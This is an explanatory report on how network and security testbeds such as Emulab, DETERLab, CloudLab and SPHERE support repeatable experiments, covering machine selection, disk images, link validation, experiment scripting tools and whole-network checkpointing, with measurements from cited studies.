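# Reproducibility lessons from network and security research testbeds such as Emulab and DETERLab

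## What shared testbeds are and what it means to repeat an experiment on them

A network testbed is a shared facility that lends researchers machines and network links. To study how a new routing program behaves, or how a worm spreads through a company's computers, a researcher writes a description of a network. The testbed's software picks free machines, loads an operating system onto each and connects them to match the description. Researchers in networking and computer security have worked this way since 2000, and two of the best-known facilities are Emulab at the University of Utah and DETERLab at the University of Southern California. Since other groups can borrow the same machines and load the same software, a testbed should also make it easier to repeat someone else's experiment.

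An experiment can be hard to repeat even on nearly identical hardware. In October 2003 a group at the University of Cambridge published speed measurements of Xen, a program that lets several operating systems share one machine. *Xen and the Art of Repeated Research* (Clark, Deshane and colleagues, 2004) describes how students at Clarkson University tried to repeat the measurements as a class project. They bought a Dell server that matched the Cambridge machine in everything important except the disk controller. Their first numbers for ordinary Linux, the baseline for judging Xen, were much lower than the published ones. They didn't find the reason until they compared configurations with the Cambridge team. Their Linux kernel had an option turned on that adds support for more than one processor, and Linux ran much faster with it off.

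Linux's multiprocessor option also changed the result of the students' network test. Four client machines sent web requests over a private local network, and the students counted the correct replies that came back within 300 milliseconds. Xen beat ordinary Linux when Linux ran without multiprocessor support. When Linux ran with it, the two were nearly level, as the Cambridge group had reported. The Cambridge group had published some results with the option on and some with it off, each time choosing the setting that favoured Linux over their own system, so the difference was not due to anyone's mistake. Clark and colleagues called this choice honourable but found that it made the work harder to repeat.

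### Simulation, emulation and the live internet

The amount of this trouble a researcher meets depends on the kind of network the experiment runs on. In a simulation, a program computes how a modelled network would behave, without running the real software. The experimenter controls nearly everything, including the random numbers, which come in the same order whenever the generator starts from the same seed. Ricci, Wong and colleagues (2015) add in *Apt*, a paper on a Utah testbed of that name, that old simulations keep working as long as someone maintains the simulator, and that nobody has to keep a room full of machines. The drawback is that the results describe the model, so a bug in a real router's code cannot show up unless somebody wrote it into the simulation. Most simulators also suit only certain kinds of experiment.

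Emulation means running real operating systems and programs on a network whose links or machines are imitations. For example, a computer placed between two others in the same rack can delay every packet by 50 milliseconds, so that their connection behaves like a line across a continent. Emulation exposes real bugs because the code is real, but the imitation may be inaccurate. Handigol and colleagues (2012), in *Reproducible Network Experiments Using Container-Based Emulation*, worked with a cheap form of emulation that puts virtual computers, switches and links on one server. They credited it with many of the best features of simulators and hardware testbeds but regarded its performance as unproven, so they checked it by trying to reproduce key results from published network experiments. Their university, Stanford, used the same exercise in a course. *Learning Networking by Reproducing Research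 Results* (Yan and McKeown, 2017) reports that in five years the course assigned over 200 students to reproduce results from more than 40 networking papers.

The third option is to experiment on the internet itself. Researchers could do this on PlanetLab, a network of servers at universities and research laboratories around the world. Their experiments were exposed to real traffic and real people, including malicious ones. Larry Peterson, one of PlanetLab's founders, recalled in Systems Approach's *It's Been a Fun Ride* (2020) that users also got angry emails from system administrators, copyright complaints and FBI subpoenas. Users had to give up control over network conditions. Other people's traffic slowed or sped up their experiments, and they could not recreate earlier conditions to repeat a test. *Creating Repeatable Computer Science and Networking Experiments on Shared, Public Testbeds*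 (Edwards, Liu and Riga, 2015) contrasts this with DETERLab, whose isolation from the public internet allows security experiments that would be unsafe on a connected testbed.

### The testbeds since 2000

The Utah group has run Emulab since April 2000. *An Experimentation Workbench for Replayable Networking Research* (Eide, Stoller and Lepreau, 2007) reports that, as of October 2006, Emulab had over 1,500 users from more than 225 institutions. Those users had run over 18,000 experiments in the previous twelve months, and more than a dozen other testbeds around the world were using Emulab's software.

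PlanetLab grew out of a meeting of 30 researchers in Berkeley in March 2002, where a research director at Intel offered to buy the first 100 servers. By October those servers were running at 42 sites. According to PlanetLab's archived website, over 9,000 researchers used it, and at its peak it had 1,353 machines at 717 sites in 48 countries. The American operation closed at the end of May 2020. A European branch carried on and now sends its users to a successor called PlanetLab V3 (PlanetLab Europe, 2026).

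Security researchers needed a place where they could release worms and flood a network with attack traffic without harming anyone. The DETER project, which began with US government funding in 2003, built one on Emulab's software. *DeterLab Testbed for Cybersecurity Experimentation* (Benzel, Mirkovic and colleagues, 2025) dates its continuous operation from 2005. According to SPHERE, the project that has since replaced it, DETERLab helped educate more than 20,000 students, far more than the 1,042 researchers it served, who came from 389 teams and 46 countries.

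Later facilities moved towards cloud computing. CloudLab, which the Utah group runs with other universities, lends researchers whole machines so they can build their own clouds. In *Testbeds for Reproducible Research*, Nussbaum described it as a recent arrival alongside Grid'5000, a French testbed with about 1,200 machines and 550 users a year.

In October 2023 the US National Science Foundation funded SPHERE, a four-year project to build a successor to DETERLab, with reproducible experiments as a stated aim. The SPHERE team reported in a December 2024 article for USENIX, an association of computer-systems researchers, that it had opened the new testbed to trial users that July, moved DETERLab's users to it and shut DETERLab down. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) reported in *SPHERE* that about 130 researchers were using the testbed in March 2026, along with 200 to 1,000 students each semester.

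### Repeat, reproduce, fidelity

Repeating an experiment means running it again with the same materials on the same kind of testbed. Reproducing it means that another group obtains consistent results, possibly on a different testbed. The materials are the code, data, scripts and disk images (copies of a machine's whole disk) that authors publish with a study. Computer scientists usually call these "artifacts", but they also use that word for an effect on the results that comes from the testbed and not from the thing under study. This report calls the first "shared materials" and the second "testbed distortion".

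Authors do not agree on the verbs either. Clark and colleagues called their work "repeated research" and then asked whether they could "reproduce" the Xen results, meaning the same thing by both. Feitelson (2015), in *From Repeatability to Reproducibility and Corroboration*, tried to bring order with five separate terms. Tarman and colleagues (2021), who moved a security experiment from one emulated testbed to another, needed a word for results that survive such a move. Some of the usages in circulation are these:

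| Author | Word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feitelson | repetition | rerunning someone's experiment with their original materials |
| Feitelson | replication | rebuilding the materials exactly, then doing the same experiment |
| Feitelson | reproduction | recreating the idea of the experiment with one's own materials |
| Ricci and colleagues | repeatability | the same results under the same conditions |
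| Eide and colleagues | replayability | running it again, unchanged or modified, in a system that also supplies the machines |
| Tarman and colleagues | reproducibility | independent confirmation of the same experiment's results |

Feitelson argues that repeating an experiment exactly adds no confidence in its findings. Someone who compiles a colleague's program and gets the same output has not shown that the program is correct, because the copy contains any flaw in the original. He still sees value in exact repetition because authors who prepare an experiment for others to rerun must write down every setting, and a rerun that fails can expose an assumption nobody knew they had made. The processor option in the Xen study is one of his examples.

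Feitelson does allow an exception when the claim concerns the execution itself, such as unusually low power consumption. This exception covers much testbed work, because many network experiments measure how fast, how late or how reliably packets arrive, which are all facts about an execution. Repetition also gives later work a baseline. When a reproduction fails, many things have usually changed at once, and the only way to find the one responsible is to return to the original experiment and change it one step at a time. Feitelson gives the example of a bandwidth test that uses message sizes in powers of two. Rerunning it with sizes in steps of 10 kilobytes may reveal effects of packet splitting that the original sizes hid.

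Fidelity is how closely the test network behaves like a real network in the respects that matter to the question. An emulated network can have one kind of fidelity without another. Yang, Liu and colleagues use "functional fidelity" to mean that unmodified programs run on the emulated network, while Handigol and colleagues were concerned about "performance fidelity", which is whether its timings can be trusted.

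Not every part of a test network needs the same care. Edwards and colleagues advise researchers to draw a boundary around the system under test, represent everything inside it faithfully, and accept less fidelity outside it. They give the example of measuring how long routers take to agree on new paths after a link fails. An earlier, similar experiment had run on a testbed whose underlying cables formed a star, which affected packet travel times. They judged that this did not matter for measuring the routers alone. But their measurement was part of a larger study of how to choose stand-by routers, where the cable layout had a big effect on the results, so they used a testbed with a more realistic mesh.

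### A definition with a tolerance in it

Ricci and colleagues give the most exact definition of a repeatable experiment. An experiment runs a system under test, S, in an execution environment, E, on input data, I, and produces output data, O. The output may be what the system computes, how well it performs, or both. Running S again produces O′. The experiment is repeatable if O′ = O or, where the output is a performance figure or has some element of chance, if O′ is within an acceptable distance ε of O.

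Most of the difficulty lies in E, the environment, which Ricci and colleagues define as all the hardware and software needed to run the experiment, including the processors, memory, disks, network, operating system and libraries, and how each is configured. To show how often the environment causes failures, they cite a survey by Collberg and others, who looked for the code behind more than 600 computer science papers. They found code for 44 percent and got 44 percent of that to run, or about one paper in five. Of the 126 compilation failures, 60 came from trouble recreating the environment, such as a missing library or unavailable hardware, and another 35 may have had the same cause. A follow-up by another group suggested that more time and expertise would overcome many of these failures, so the survey is better evidence of how much work it takes to rerun code than of whether it can be done.

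How exact E must be depends on the output being measured. A virtual machine with the right software may be enough to measure how large a routing program's tables grow. The time the program takes to recover from a failure can be affected by the processor, the network card and anything else running on the machine, and Ricci and colleagues recommend physical hardware for measuring it.

Choosing the tolerance ε takes judgement. In the Xen study, once the students had fixed the processor option, they compared four scores with the Cambridge ones, each giving Xen's speed as a fraction of ordinary Linux's. For compiling the Linux kernel they got 0.943 where Cambridge had 0.970. Two database tests gave 0.892 against 0.919 and 0.905 against 0.953, and a file-server test gave 0.962 against 0.957. With ε at 0.05, all four results count as repeated. At 0.03 one of the database tests fails, and at 0.01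 only the file-server test passes. That test was also by far the noisiest, with a standard deviation of 0.182, so its close match may be luck. The kernel compilation had a standard deviation of only 0.003, so its gap of 0.027 is a real difference, though too small to change anyone's view of Xen. If ε is chosen without regard to the noise or the size of the claimed effect, the test can accept a chance match or reject a sound result.

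Ricci and colleagues apply their definition only to what they call closed-world experiments. In these, every factor that affects the output lies inside the execution environment, and the experimenter can define that environment closely enough to control or observe each factor. This excludes most work done on PlanetLab, where strangers' traffic was part of every measurement, and any security experiment that depends on live attackers or users' unscripted choices.

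Even a testbed only approximates a closed world. On Apt, all machines shared a control network whose traffic no single experimenter could control, and the disk images did not include the firmware in the motherboard and network card. Ricci and colleagues acknowledge that a well-sealed environment also carries a risk, because if a whole field runs its experiments on one kind of machine, a distortion caused by the testbed will repeat perfectly and researchers may mistake it for a fact about the world. Ricci and colleagues therefore want a platform to offer varied as well as consistent hardware, and they concede that Apt, with two types of machine, offered little variety.

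These questions have come up again because AI developers and government institutes now use emulated networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how well AI agents can break into computer systems. In Ricci and colleagues' terms, the agent is the system under test and the range is its execution environment, so a change in the score can come from either.

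## How Emulab builds the same network twice

Emulab's software builds each network from a written file, so a second build does not depend on anyone's memory of the first. Eide and colleagues print a sample file of about twenty lines that requests two machines, a client and a server, on a local network with a speed of 100 megabits per second (Mb/s) and no added delay. The software does some things with this file the same way in every build and decides others anew each time.

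### The written description

The file has a static part and a dynamic part. The static part lists the two machines and the link between them, and gives each machine a "program agent", a testbed process that starts programs for the experimenter. The dynamic part lists events that start the server, run a setup script on the client, and then run the client itself. Users write the file in an extended version of the language used by the ns network simulator and submit it through a website. Emulab parses the file and stores the experiment in a database until the user wants machines for it.

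Everything the user specifies stays the same from one build to the next. The sample file doesn't specify a type of computer or an operating system, although Emulab lets users specify both. The testbed therefore has to select them at swap-in, the step that turns the stored description into a running network, and it may select different ones next time.

### Choosing the machines

At swap-in, a program called assign first searches for free machines and cables that fit the request. *A Solver for the Network Testbed Mapping Problem* (Ricci, Alfeld and Lepreau, 2003) describes how assign worked when Emulab had 168 PCs of two speeds, attached to three network switches. The connections between switches were the bottleneck, because many experiments might have to share them. Finding the best placement is at least as hard as the travelling-salesman problem, so assign finds a good one in seconds instead.

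The program gives every possible placement a score, and lower is better. Each physical machine adds 0.20 and each switch 0.50. A link within one switch adds 0.02, and a link between switches adds 0.20. Each group of interchangeable machines that the placement uses adds 0.50, which favours uniform hardware. Machines are interchangeable only if they have the same hardware and the same connections to the same switches. Splitting the sample's client and server between two switches would score 1.18 higher than keeping them together: 0.18 for the link between switches, 0.50 for the second switch and 0.50 for the second group.

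To find a low score, assign uses simulated annealing, a kind of random search. It first places every requested machine, then moves one machine at a time. It accepts any move that improves the score. Early on, it also accepts many moves that worsen the score, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre placement, but it accepts fewer of these as the search goes on. It separately counts broken rules, such as more traffic between two switches than their connection can carry. If every placement it finds breaks a rule, the swap-in fails and assign prints the rules that its best attempt broke.

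The search treats interchangeable machines as a single choice. In 2003 this reduced the 168 PCs to four groups and made the search much faster. It also means the sample's client may run on one PC today and another next week, under the same name in the file. Users can narrow the choice by requesting a type, such as the 850 MHz PCs, or by asking that a set of machines all be of one type without saying which. They can also tie a requested machine to one particular PC, but that PC then has to be free.

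### Refusing what does not fit

Emulab allocates resources conservatively. In most experiments, it gives each requested machine a whole physical machine and each link its full bandwidth, even if the experiment never uses it. Ricci, Alfeld and Lepreau contrast this with ModelNet, an emulator for very large networks, which allocates more link capacity than it has because not every link will be busy at once. ModelNet can detect an overload, and the user can then simplify the emulated network and try again. Emulab's operators wanted to rule out distortions from overload in advance, because one user's traffic could otherwise slow down another user's experiment.

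A request can fail even when enough machines are free. In June 2020, a user of an Emulab testbed asked its administrators why an experiment would not start (burnettb317, 2020, *Swap-in problems of limited resources when using "special nodes"*). The user had counted 33 suitable machines, and the log showed only eight errors, all about bandwidth.

*How to Build a Better Testbed* (Hermenier and Ricci, 2012) measured how often this policy turned people away, using Emulab's records of 504,226 network descriptions that users had submitted for 13,057 experiments between 2003 and 2011. Four-fifths of the experiments with one physical machine per requested machine used fewer than 20 machines. Yet Emulab accepted only half of the requests for 20 machines, even though 20 machines made up only about 3 percent of the facility. Some users then asked for fewer machines. Others used multiplexing, which puts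 several virtual machines on one physical machine, but only in 5 percent of experiments. Hermenier and Ricci suspect that users with large experiments also left out link shaping to save machines. If so, the shortage was changing what people studied, and anyone repeating a large experiment would face the same pressure to alter it.

The connections between switches were rarely the bottleneck. When Hermenier and Ricci replayed users' requests for one group of 160 machines in a simulation, the traffic reserved between its two switches never went above 1.1 gigabits per second, out of 8 available. Emulab instead ran short of the machines that people wanted. It had kept its old PCs in service partly so that researchers could reproduce results published on them. But by the end of the period almost nobody requested the old types by name, so keeping the hardware was evidently not enough to get people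 to repeat old work on it.

Hermenier and Ricci also estimated the cost of supporting the most demanding experiments without bottlenecks. They simulated two testbeds of 148 machines each. The one with large switches could run every experiment in the workload and cost about $499,000, 28 percent more than the one with small switches, which cost about $390,000. The cheaper testbed turned away 142 requests, or roughly 1 percent, mostly for large local networks. In a simulation with about 140 refusals, 57 were mistakes because the random search had missed a way to fit the network. A user whose request fails may therefore succeed by submitting the same file again.

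### Loading the disks

Once the machines are chosen, Emulab copies a disk image onto each one. The copying software, Frisbee, skips unused disk blocks, compresses the rest and sends them to many machines at once, so loading usually takes a few minutes. Copying the image makes experiments much more repeatable because it removes whatever the previous user left on the disk and starts each machine from a known state.

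A request that doesn't specify a disk image doesn't fully define the state of the machines. The sample file doesn't name one, so its two machines would get the default. In *Operational Experiences with Disk Imaging in a Multi-Tenant Datacenter* (2014), Atkinson, Wong and Ricci examined 279,972 image loads on Emulab between March 2009 and March 2013. About 9 percent came from requests that didn't specify an image. Emulab used two default systems in those four years, Red Hat Linux 9 and Fedora 10, so the same file could produce machines running either.

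A user who wants certainty can load a standard image, customise it and save the result under a new name. Of the 368 projects in the records, 137 did this at least once, and these home-made images accounted for 44 percent of all loads. Most were short-lived, and users requested 196 of the 619 on only one day, apparently for a single experiment.

Emulab allows users to change or delete saved images, so a name in an old file may point to different contents or to nothing. Atkinson and colleagues could find only 267 of the 714 images in the request records. The missing images were less popular and made up only about 16 percent of the loads, but an experiment that used one of them can no longer start from the same disk.

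### Connecting the machines

Emulab has two physical networks. The control network carries disk images, shared files and remote logins, and connects to the internet. The other carries only experiment traffic. To join the sample's client and server, Emulab sets up a virtual LAN on the second network by configuring the switches so that the two machines can reach each other but nobody else's machines, wherever their cables are plugged in. CloudLab still works this way. *The Control Network*, a chapter of CloudLab's manual, explains that each experiment's network is isolated from the others and disappears when the experiment ends. It also covers common mistakes that send an experiment's traffic over the control network, so that the researcher measures a network everybody shares.

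If a link needs a delay, or a speed that Ethernet does not offer, Emulab places an extra computer, called a "delay node", between the two ends to run the traffic-shaping program Dummynet. In the experiments of up to 50 machines that Hermenier and Ricci studied, delay nodes made up 10 to 40 percent of the machines. The sample needs no delay nodes at Utah because 100 Mb/s is a standard Ethernet speed and the requested delay is zero.

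Another testbed may build the same link differently. For *Designing Repeatable Experiments on an Emulab Testbed*, Perez-Garcia, Siaterlis and Masera (2012) ran Emulab's software at a European Commission research centre in Ispra, Italy. They also requested a 100 Mb/s network with two machines. All the network ports on their testbed ran at 1,000 Mb/s, and they relied on delay nodes to reduce the speed to 100 Mb/s. Their written request was much like the sample, but the packets had to pass through these additional computers.

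### Checking the build against the description

With so many steps, something will sometimes go wrong without anyone noticing. Anderson, Hibler and colleagues (2006), in *Automatic Online Validation of Network Configuration in the Emulab Network Testbed*, counted 500,000 lines of code and 3,000 pieces of hardware behind Emulab's experiments, all liable to change. They found that ordinary software testing could not guarantee correct networks, so they wrote Linktest, which checks each network from end to end while Emulab is setting it up. Linktest shares no code with the rest of Emulab. A bug in shared code could make both misread a description in the same way, and the faulty network would pass the check.

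Linktest is still in use on CloudLab, where users can start it with a button. According to a note by the developer Leigh Stoller, it blocks other changes to the experiment while the test runs, and it cannot test links between machines at different sites.

An exchange on CloudLab's user list shows the sort of fault Linktest is meant to catch. In April, Baran (2026) reported in *Experimental IP unavailable* that the experiment link on some machines would not come up. Mike Hibler, who had helped to write Linktest, answered that the operating system sometimes failed to detect the network card when those machines started. Switching the power off and on usually fixed this, but an ordinary reboot did not. On another type of machine, the problem was that the user's description lacked a link speed, which that hardware needed. Hibler recommended Linktest as a quick way to check whether the connections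 matched the description. It could have shown that the link was dead before anyone took measurements on it, though it would not have supplied the missing speed.

### Starting programs and traffic on time

Emulab then runs the events in the sample's dynamic part. At time zero it starts the server and, without waiting for the server to finish, runs the client's setup script. When that script ends, the client starts. The order is the same in every run, but the timing depends on how long each step takes. The file doesn't make the client wait until the server is ready, so the client's first requests could fail if the server started unusually slowly.

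Perez-Garcia and colleagues measured how precisely Emulab keeps to a timetable. They scheduled two 5-second bursts of traffic, 20 seconds apart, and built the network afresh 20 times. On average, the first burst lasted 4.94 seconds, the gap 20.08 and the second burst 4.86, each with a standard deviation of at most 63 milliseconds. They attribute the variation to the time a command takes to reach the machine, the scheduling of its processor, and the network cards, cables and switch on the way to the recorder. They consider this precise enough for experiments with events seconds apart, which seems right. An experiment that depends on two machines acting within a few milliseconds of each other would need more precise timing.

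They also compared four tools that produce traffic. Iperf and Emulab's built-in generator send artificial packets at a steady rate. TCPreplay and TCPivo play back a recording of real traffic. Each tool ran ten times with the same settings and should have produced 30 seconds of traffic.

| Tool | Traffic | Average duration (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iperf | artificial | 30.00 | 0.00 |
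| Emulab's generator | artificial | 30.07 | 0.02 |
| TCPivo | recorded | 30.00 | 0.00 |
| TCPreplay | recorded | 48.45 | 3.27 |

TCPreplay's replays lasted over 50% longer than the original recording, and their length varied from run to run. Its data rate differed from the original by up to 2 Mb/s, whereas TCPivo's differed by only kilobits per second. Perez-Garcia and colleagues advise Emulab users to choose TCPivo. They did not look for the cause of the difference and tested only one recording on one testbed, so TCPreplay may not perform this badly elsewhere. Even so, their tests show that an experimenter can use the same machines, disk images and recording and still get different background traffic in every run.

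### Swapping out and building again

When the user finishes, Emulab swaps the experiment out. It returns the machines to the pool but keeps the description in the database and any files the user saved on the central file server. Because machines are scarce, users are expected to release them between sessions, so rebuilding is routine. The records that Hermenier and Ricci studied contain about 39 submissions per experiment.

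Perez-Garcia and colleagues tested how much results change when an experiment runs on different machines. One machine sent packets to another at rates from 1 to 100 Mb/s, and the researchers recorded how much arrived. They did this 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, they kept the same machines throughout, without releasing them between runs. In the second, they rebuilt the network each time with any machines of one model. In the third, Emulab could choose between two models, one with an AMD processor and one with an Intel.

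Below 20 Mb/s no packets were lost and all the runs agreed. At higher rates the results varied, and they varied more when Emulab had more freedom to choose machines. At the worst sending rate, the standard deviation was 1.63 percent of the average with the same machines, 3.52 percent with machines of one model and 4.98 percent with machines of both models. That is close enough for many purposes, but if a researcher runs two programs once each under heavy load, in separate builds, a 3 percent difference is weak evidence that one is faster.

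Emulab does not let users choose their delay nodes, so the only way to keep the same ones in the first condition was to leave the network in place. The second condition therefore changed the machines and also rebuilt the network, and some of the extra variation may come from the rebuilding rather than the change of machines.

The same measurements also show that builds can agree closely and still be inaccurate. Dummynet could not keep up with the stream of small packets and dropped many of them. In build after build, a link described as 100 Mb/s delivered less than 30 Mb/s, even when the sender was transmitting at 100 Mb/s.

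## Recording what the experimenter did, so that it can be run again

Rebuilding a network gives a researcher machines, disks and links like those used before, but not the procedure for running the experiment. That procedure may be in a script in someone's home directory, in commands typed at a terminal, or only in a person's memory. Eide and colleagues quote a warning from Vern Paxson, who studies internet measurement. He had learned from painful experience that researchers who return to their own complex study after a long break often can't reproduce its findings, because they have lost the detailed understanding they built up while analysing the data.

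Even a very small procedure leaves room for differences. For *Improving Testbed Experiment Design Through Shifting User Interface Emphasis*, Bartlett, Mirkovic and Blythe asked testbed users to set up three machines, X, Y and Z. X had to send Y a ping, a small test packet, and Y had to ping Z after receiving it. Of the nine people who finished the study, only two wrote a complete procedure using their usual tools. Three came close, and four left out large parts. One person's script told X to ping Y, waited two seconds and then told Y to ping Z. This normally gives the right sequence, but if the network loses the first packet, Y pings Z anyway. The participants had only 20 minutes, so real experiments probably get more care, but their procedures are also much longer.

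### What Emulab's first model left out

Emulab could already start programs in a set order, but Eide and colleagues found six faults in the way it handled experiments:

- An experiment was both a description of a network and a claim on machines, so a user could not build two copies of one description at the same time.
- Emulab could not show that several experiments belonged together, although a careful study often repeats an experiment with one setting changed.
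- It did not separate the individual trials within a session, or show that one trial depended on another.
- Users had to arrange for themselves how to collect data and compare it across experiments.
- Emulab stored the network file but did not keep it together with the software, input data and settings that the experiment also needed.
- It gave users no help in tracking how a study changed over time.

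DETERLab ran on Emulab's software and had similar gaps. According to *The DETER Project* (Mirkovic, Benzel and colleagues, 2010), its experiment descriptions contained little more than a wiring diagram and some initial settings for each machine.

### Templates, instances, runs and records

The Utah group responded with an "experimentation workbench", an extension of Emulab that splits an experiment into several parts. A template holds the network file together with the programs, scripts and input data. Users can't change an existing template, so if a user adds a client script, the workbench creates a new template and keeps the old one. The versions form a tree, and the user can go back to any of them. A template can also have parameters, such as the number of clients, so that it can describe a family of networks.

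When the user fills in the parameters and requests machines, the workbench creates an instance. Each instance gets its own copy of the template's files, so two instances can exist at once without overwriting each other's data. Within an instance, the user does one or more runs and can change the parameters at the start of each.

At the end of a run, the workbench stops the programs, collects their logs and output, and saves everything in a permanent record. A "Replay" button builds a new instance from a record, using the original network file, scripts and parameter values. The replay produces its own record. Users who prefer to type commands as they go can have the workbench store the commands and replay them later without the long pauses.

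### Three case studies at Utah

In late 2006, several members of the Utah group used a prototype of the workbench for their own research for about a month. They were experienced Emulab users who had not designed the workbench. They tested the software hard, but their experience is weak evidence of how well a newcomer could use it.

The first study involved the developers of Flexlab, a system that measures network conditions on PlanetLab and imitates them on Emulab. Before using the workbench, they edited the network file by hand for each experiment, passed options to scripts that started and stopped the trials, and archived results by hand or not at all. With the workbench, the options became parameters, and the testbed saved their values for every run. The developers used it to manage data from dozens of experiments for a paper. They also said that bugs in the prototype sometimes made it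 slower and more painful to use than their old scripts, and that it could not work with their version-control system. They had not yet used the replay function, which was the workbench's main purpose.

In the second study, a Flexlab developer compared how the file-sharing program BitTorrent behaved on Flexlab and on PlanetLab. He automated the whole procedure, from installing the software to drawing the graphs. The prototype had problems when PlanetLab machines became unavailable between runs. He also wanted to change the entire network description between runs, which the designers had not considered. They quickly added support for this but considered the prototype's handling of failed machines unfinished.

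The third study went best. Its developer had built a large demonstration that imitated a data centre whose clusters shut down when they overheated. He used the workbench to compare two ways of sharing traffic between the clusters. Because the workbench saved the settings with each run, he no longer had to track which settings produced which results.

Saving the records was slow. A typical BitTorrent record held about 32 megabytes and took 418 seconds to collect and store. One from the data-centre study held about 72 megabytes and took 861 seconds. Even a nearly empty template took 48 seconds. Users could not safely continue until the record was complete, so Eide and colleagues planned to gather the data in the background during the next run.

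Eide and colleagues had also intended to keep templates and records forever, but their users continually asked to delete them. Although disk space was plentiful, the users wanted less clutter and did not like the idea that colleagues could look at their mistakes indefinitely. Eide and colleagues accepted that the workbench needed ways to hide or erase material. This makes the work harder to judge later, because a reader who sees only the surviving runs cannot tell how many failed attempts came before them.

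### Which state a run inherits

The Flexlab developers were also unsure whether each run started afresh or continued with the files and database left by the previous run. Between runs, the workbench restarted the programs and the experiment's clock. Clearing the logs and resetting the database were optional, and the procedure did not restore the machines' disks. If a client saves the server's replies on its disk during the first run, it can read them from there in the second and will seem faster, even though the recorded settings are identical.

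A fresh start removes the influence of earlier runs, but it also discards lengthy preparation, and some researchers want to study a system that has already been running for hours, so no single rule suits every experiment. The record has to include the starting state they choose. Eide and colleagues traced the confusion to a difference between testbeds and other laboratories. Software for managing experiments in other sciences can usually assume that the laboratory stays the same throughout, but a testbed is made of computers, which fail and change state during the experiment.

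### Profiles that leave the procedure to the user

In his 2010 talk *Toward Replayable Research in Networking and Systems*, Eide devoted four slides to challenges to replayability. By 2015, when the Utah group described its Apt testbed, it had decided not to build in tools for scripting and running experiments. Ricci and colleagues list the workbench among several systems that capture the procedure and could complement Apt, but they leave capturing it to the experimenter. Apt has something close to the workbench's versioned templates but no counterpart to its runs and records.

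Apt's version of a template is a profile, which combines a description of the machines and links with the disk images to load. A researcher usually starts from a basic profile, logs in to the machines, installs software, copies in data, and then takes a snapshot to create a new profile. Apt gives each published version its own web address, which can go into a paper. Anyone who follows that address can get machines loaded with the same software. The researcher can still correct the profile later, because Apt keeps the published version alongside the new one. CloudLab also uses profiles.

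Like Emulab, Apt selects whatever a description leaves unspecified, such as the type of machine, so Ricci and colleagues advise authors to fill in such gaps before sharing a profile. Apt also records the specific machines and switches it used each time, so a researcher can check afterwards whether two builds differed.

A profile's author writes instructions for the procedure, which typically cover which scripts to run and where to find the data. Their quality depends entirely on the author. Ricci and colleagues chose this arrangement because researchers in different fields work in different ways, but they acknowledge that it does not force anyone to automate an experiment well enough for others to repeat it easily. They also point out that a disk image preserves an environment without recording how it was made.

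### Scripting the procedure on DETERLab

DETERLab's developers focused more on the procedure. Their tool MAGI reads a file, separate from the network description, that lists what should happen during an experiment. DETERLab's *Orchestrator Guide* explains this with an example of one client and one server. The file sorts the machines into groups and gives each group an "agent", a program that can carry out certain actions. It arranges the actions in several streams that run in parallel. A stream can pause until a "trigger" occurs, which may be a message that an action has succeeded or the end of a set waiting time.

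In the guide's example, the first stream starts the server. The second waits until the server's agent reports success before starting the client. In the Emulab sample file, by contrast, the client could send requests before the server was ready. The second stream stops the client after 60 seconds and sends a message. When that message arrives, the first stream stops the server, and MAGI shuts down the agents. By default, a failed action ends the procedure.

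Such a file has to be exact. The guide's example calls the server's message "serverStarted" where the server sends it and "ServerStarted" where the client waits for it. If MAGI treats these as different names, the client will never start.

DETERLab's users worked with MAGI for more than seven years, according to *Toward Orchestration of Complex Networking Experiments* (Hussain, Jaipuria and colleagues, 2020). Classes of 40 to 75 students used it to test chat programs, and five teams in a larger project used it on 10 to 100 machines to test ways around internet censorship. Hussain and colleagues found that users could enlarge an experiment directly because a MAGI procedure does not depend on a particular network layout.

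A MAGI file works only with MAGI. Mirkovic, Bartlett and Blythe (2018) argued in *DEW* that testbed experiments are hard to repeat mostly because researchers have no standard way to write down an experiment's behaviour. They proposed a language for this, DEW ("distributed experiment workflows"). According to ISI's *Distributed Workflows for Cyberexperimentation*, a DEW description has three parts. The scenario lists who does what and in what order. The bindings connect each action to a script that performs it on a real machine. The constraints set requirements for the network, such as the number of clients. The developers also wrote programs that translate existing scripts, including MAGI's, into DEW and back. In principle, a researcher could move an experiment to another testbed by changing only the bindings and constraints.

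A DEW scenario can also be shown as a diagram with arrows between the actions. In ISI's example of an attack experiment, the diagram shows that ordinary traffic can start before the attack detector and logging do. The user probably wanted the traffic to wait and can add the missing arrows. The omission would be harder to notice in the original script.

The participants in the ping study tried a prototype based on the same idea. They described the procedure in plain English or in short formal statements, and the software generated a network file and a script. All nine generated network files passed a syntax check, whereas four of the nine handwritten files had errors. The comparison favoured the prototype because everyone had already done the task by hand. The generated scripts also had labels where a working script needs real commands. The participants still produced three different versions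 of the procedure, and in two of them Y could ping Z without having received anything from X. Bartlett and colleagues could see this at once from the diagrams, but the software had not prevented it.

### Freezing a whole running network

Another approach is to save the running experiment itself. When Emulab swaps out an experiment, it discards whatever is in the machines' memory and on their disks. Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2009), in *Transparent Checkpoints of Closed Distributed Systems in Emulab*, developed a way to freeze every machine and link in a network, save their state and continue later. They wanted the programs inside not to notice. This is harder than freezing one computer because the machines have to stop together and the packets travelling between them must not get lost. The procedure has five steps:

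1. The experimenter's machines run as virtual machines under Xen, which can save a machine's memory while it is running.
2. The testbed sends all the machines a time at which to stop. Under good conditions their clocks agree to within about 200 microseconds, so they stop almost simultaneously.
3. At that time, each machine halts its ordinary programs and its own clock. A small part of the operating system keeps working, to disconnect the virtual devices and save the state. Burtsev and colleagues call the barrier between the two parts a "temporal firewall".
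4. The delay nodes, the computers that imitate slow links, save the packets they are holding. Without this step, packets would go missing or arrive in a burst after the restart.
5. When every machine has finished, the testbed tells them all to resume. Their clocks continue from the moment they stopped, so the programs see almost no gap.

Saving entire disks could take hours, so the system saves only the parts that have changed. It also skips most of the space used by files the user has since deleted. In a test that compiled the Linux kernel and then deleted the results, skipping this space reduced the saved data from 490 megabytes to 36.

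To find out how well the freeze was hidden, Burtsev and colleagues repeated it every five seconds and took measurements from inside the experiment.

| Measurement | Normally | Around a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| A timed pause of 20 milliseconds | within 0.028 milliseconds in 97% of cases | up to 0.08 milliseconds off |
| A calculation taking 236.6 milliseconds | within 9 milliseconds in 90% of cases | up to 27 milliseconds off |
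| Gap between packets on a fast link | 0.018 milliseconds on average | 0.33 to 5.8 milliseconds |

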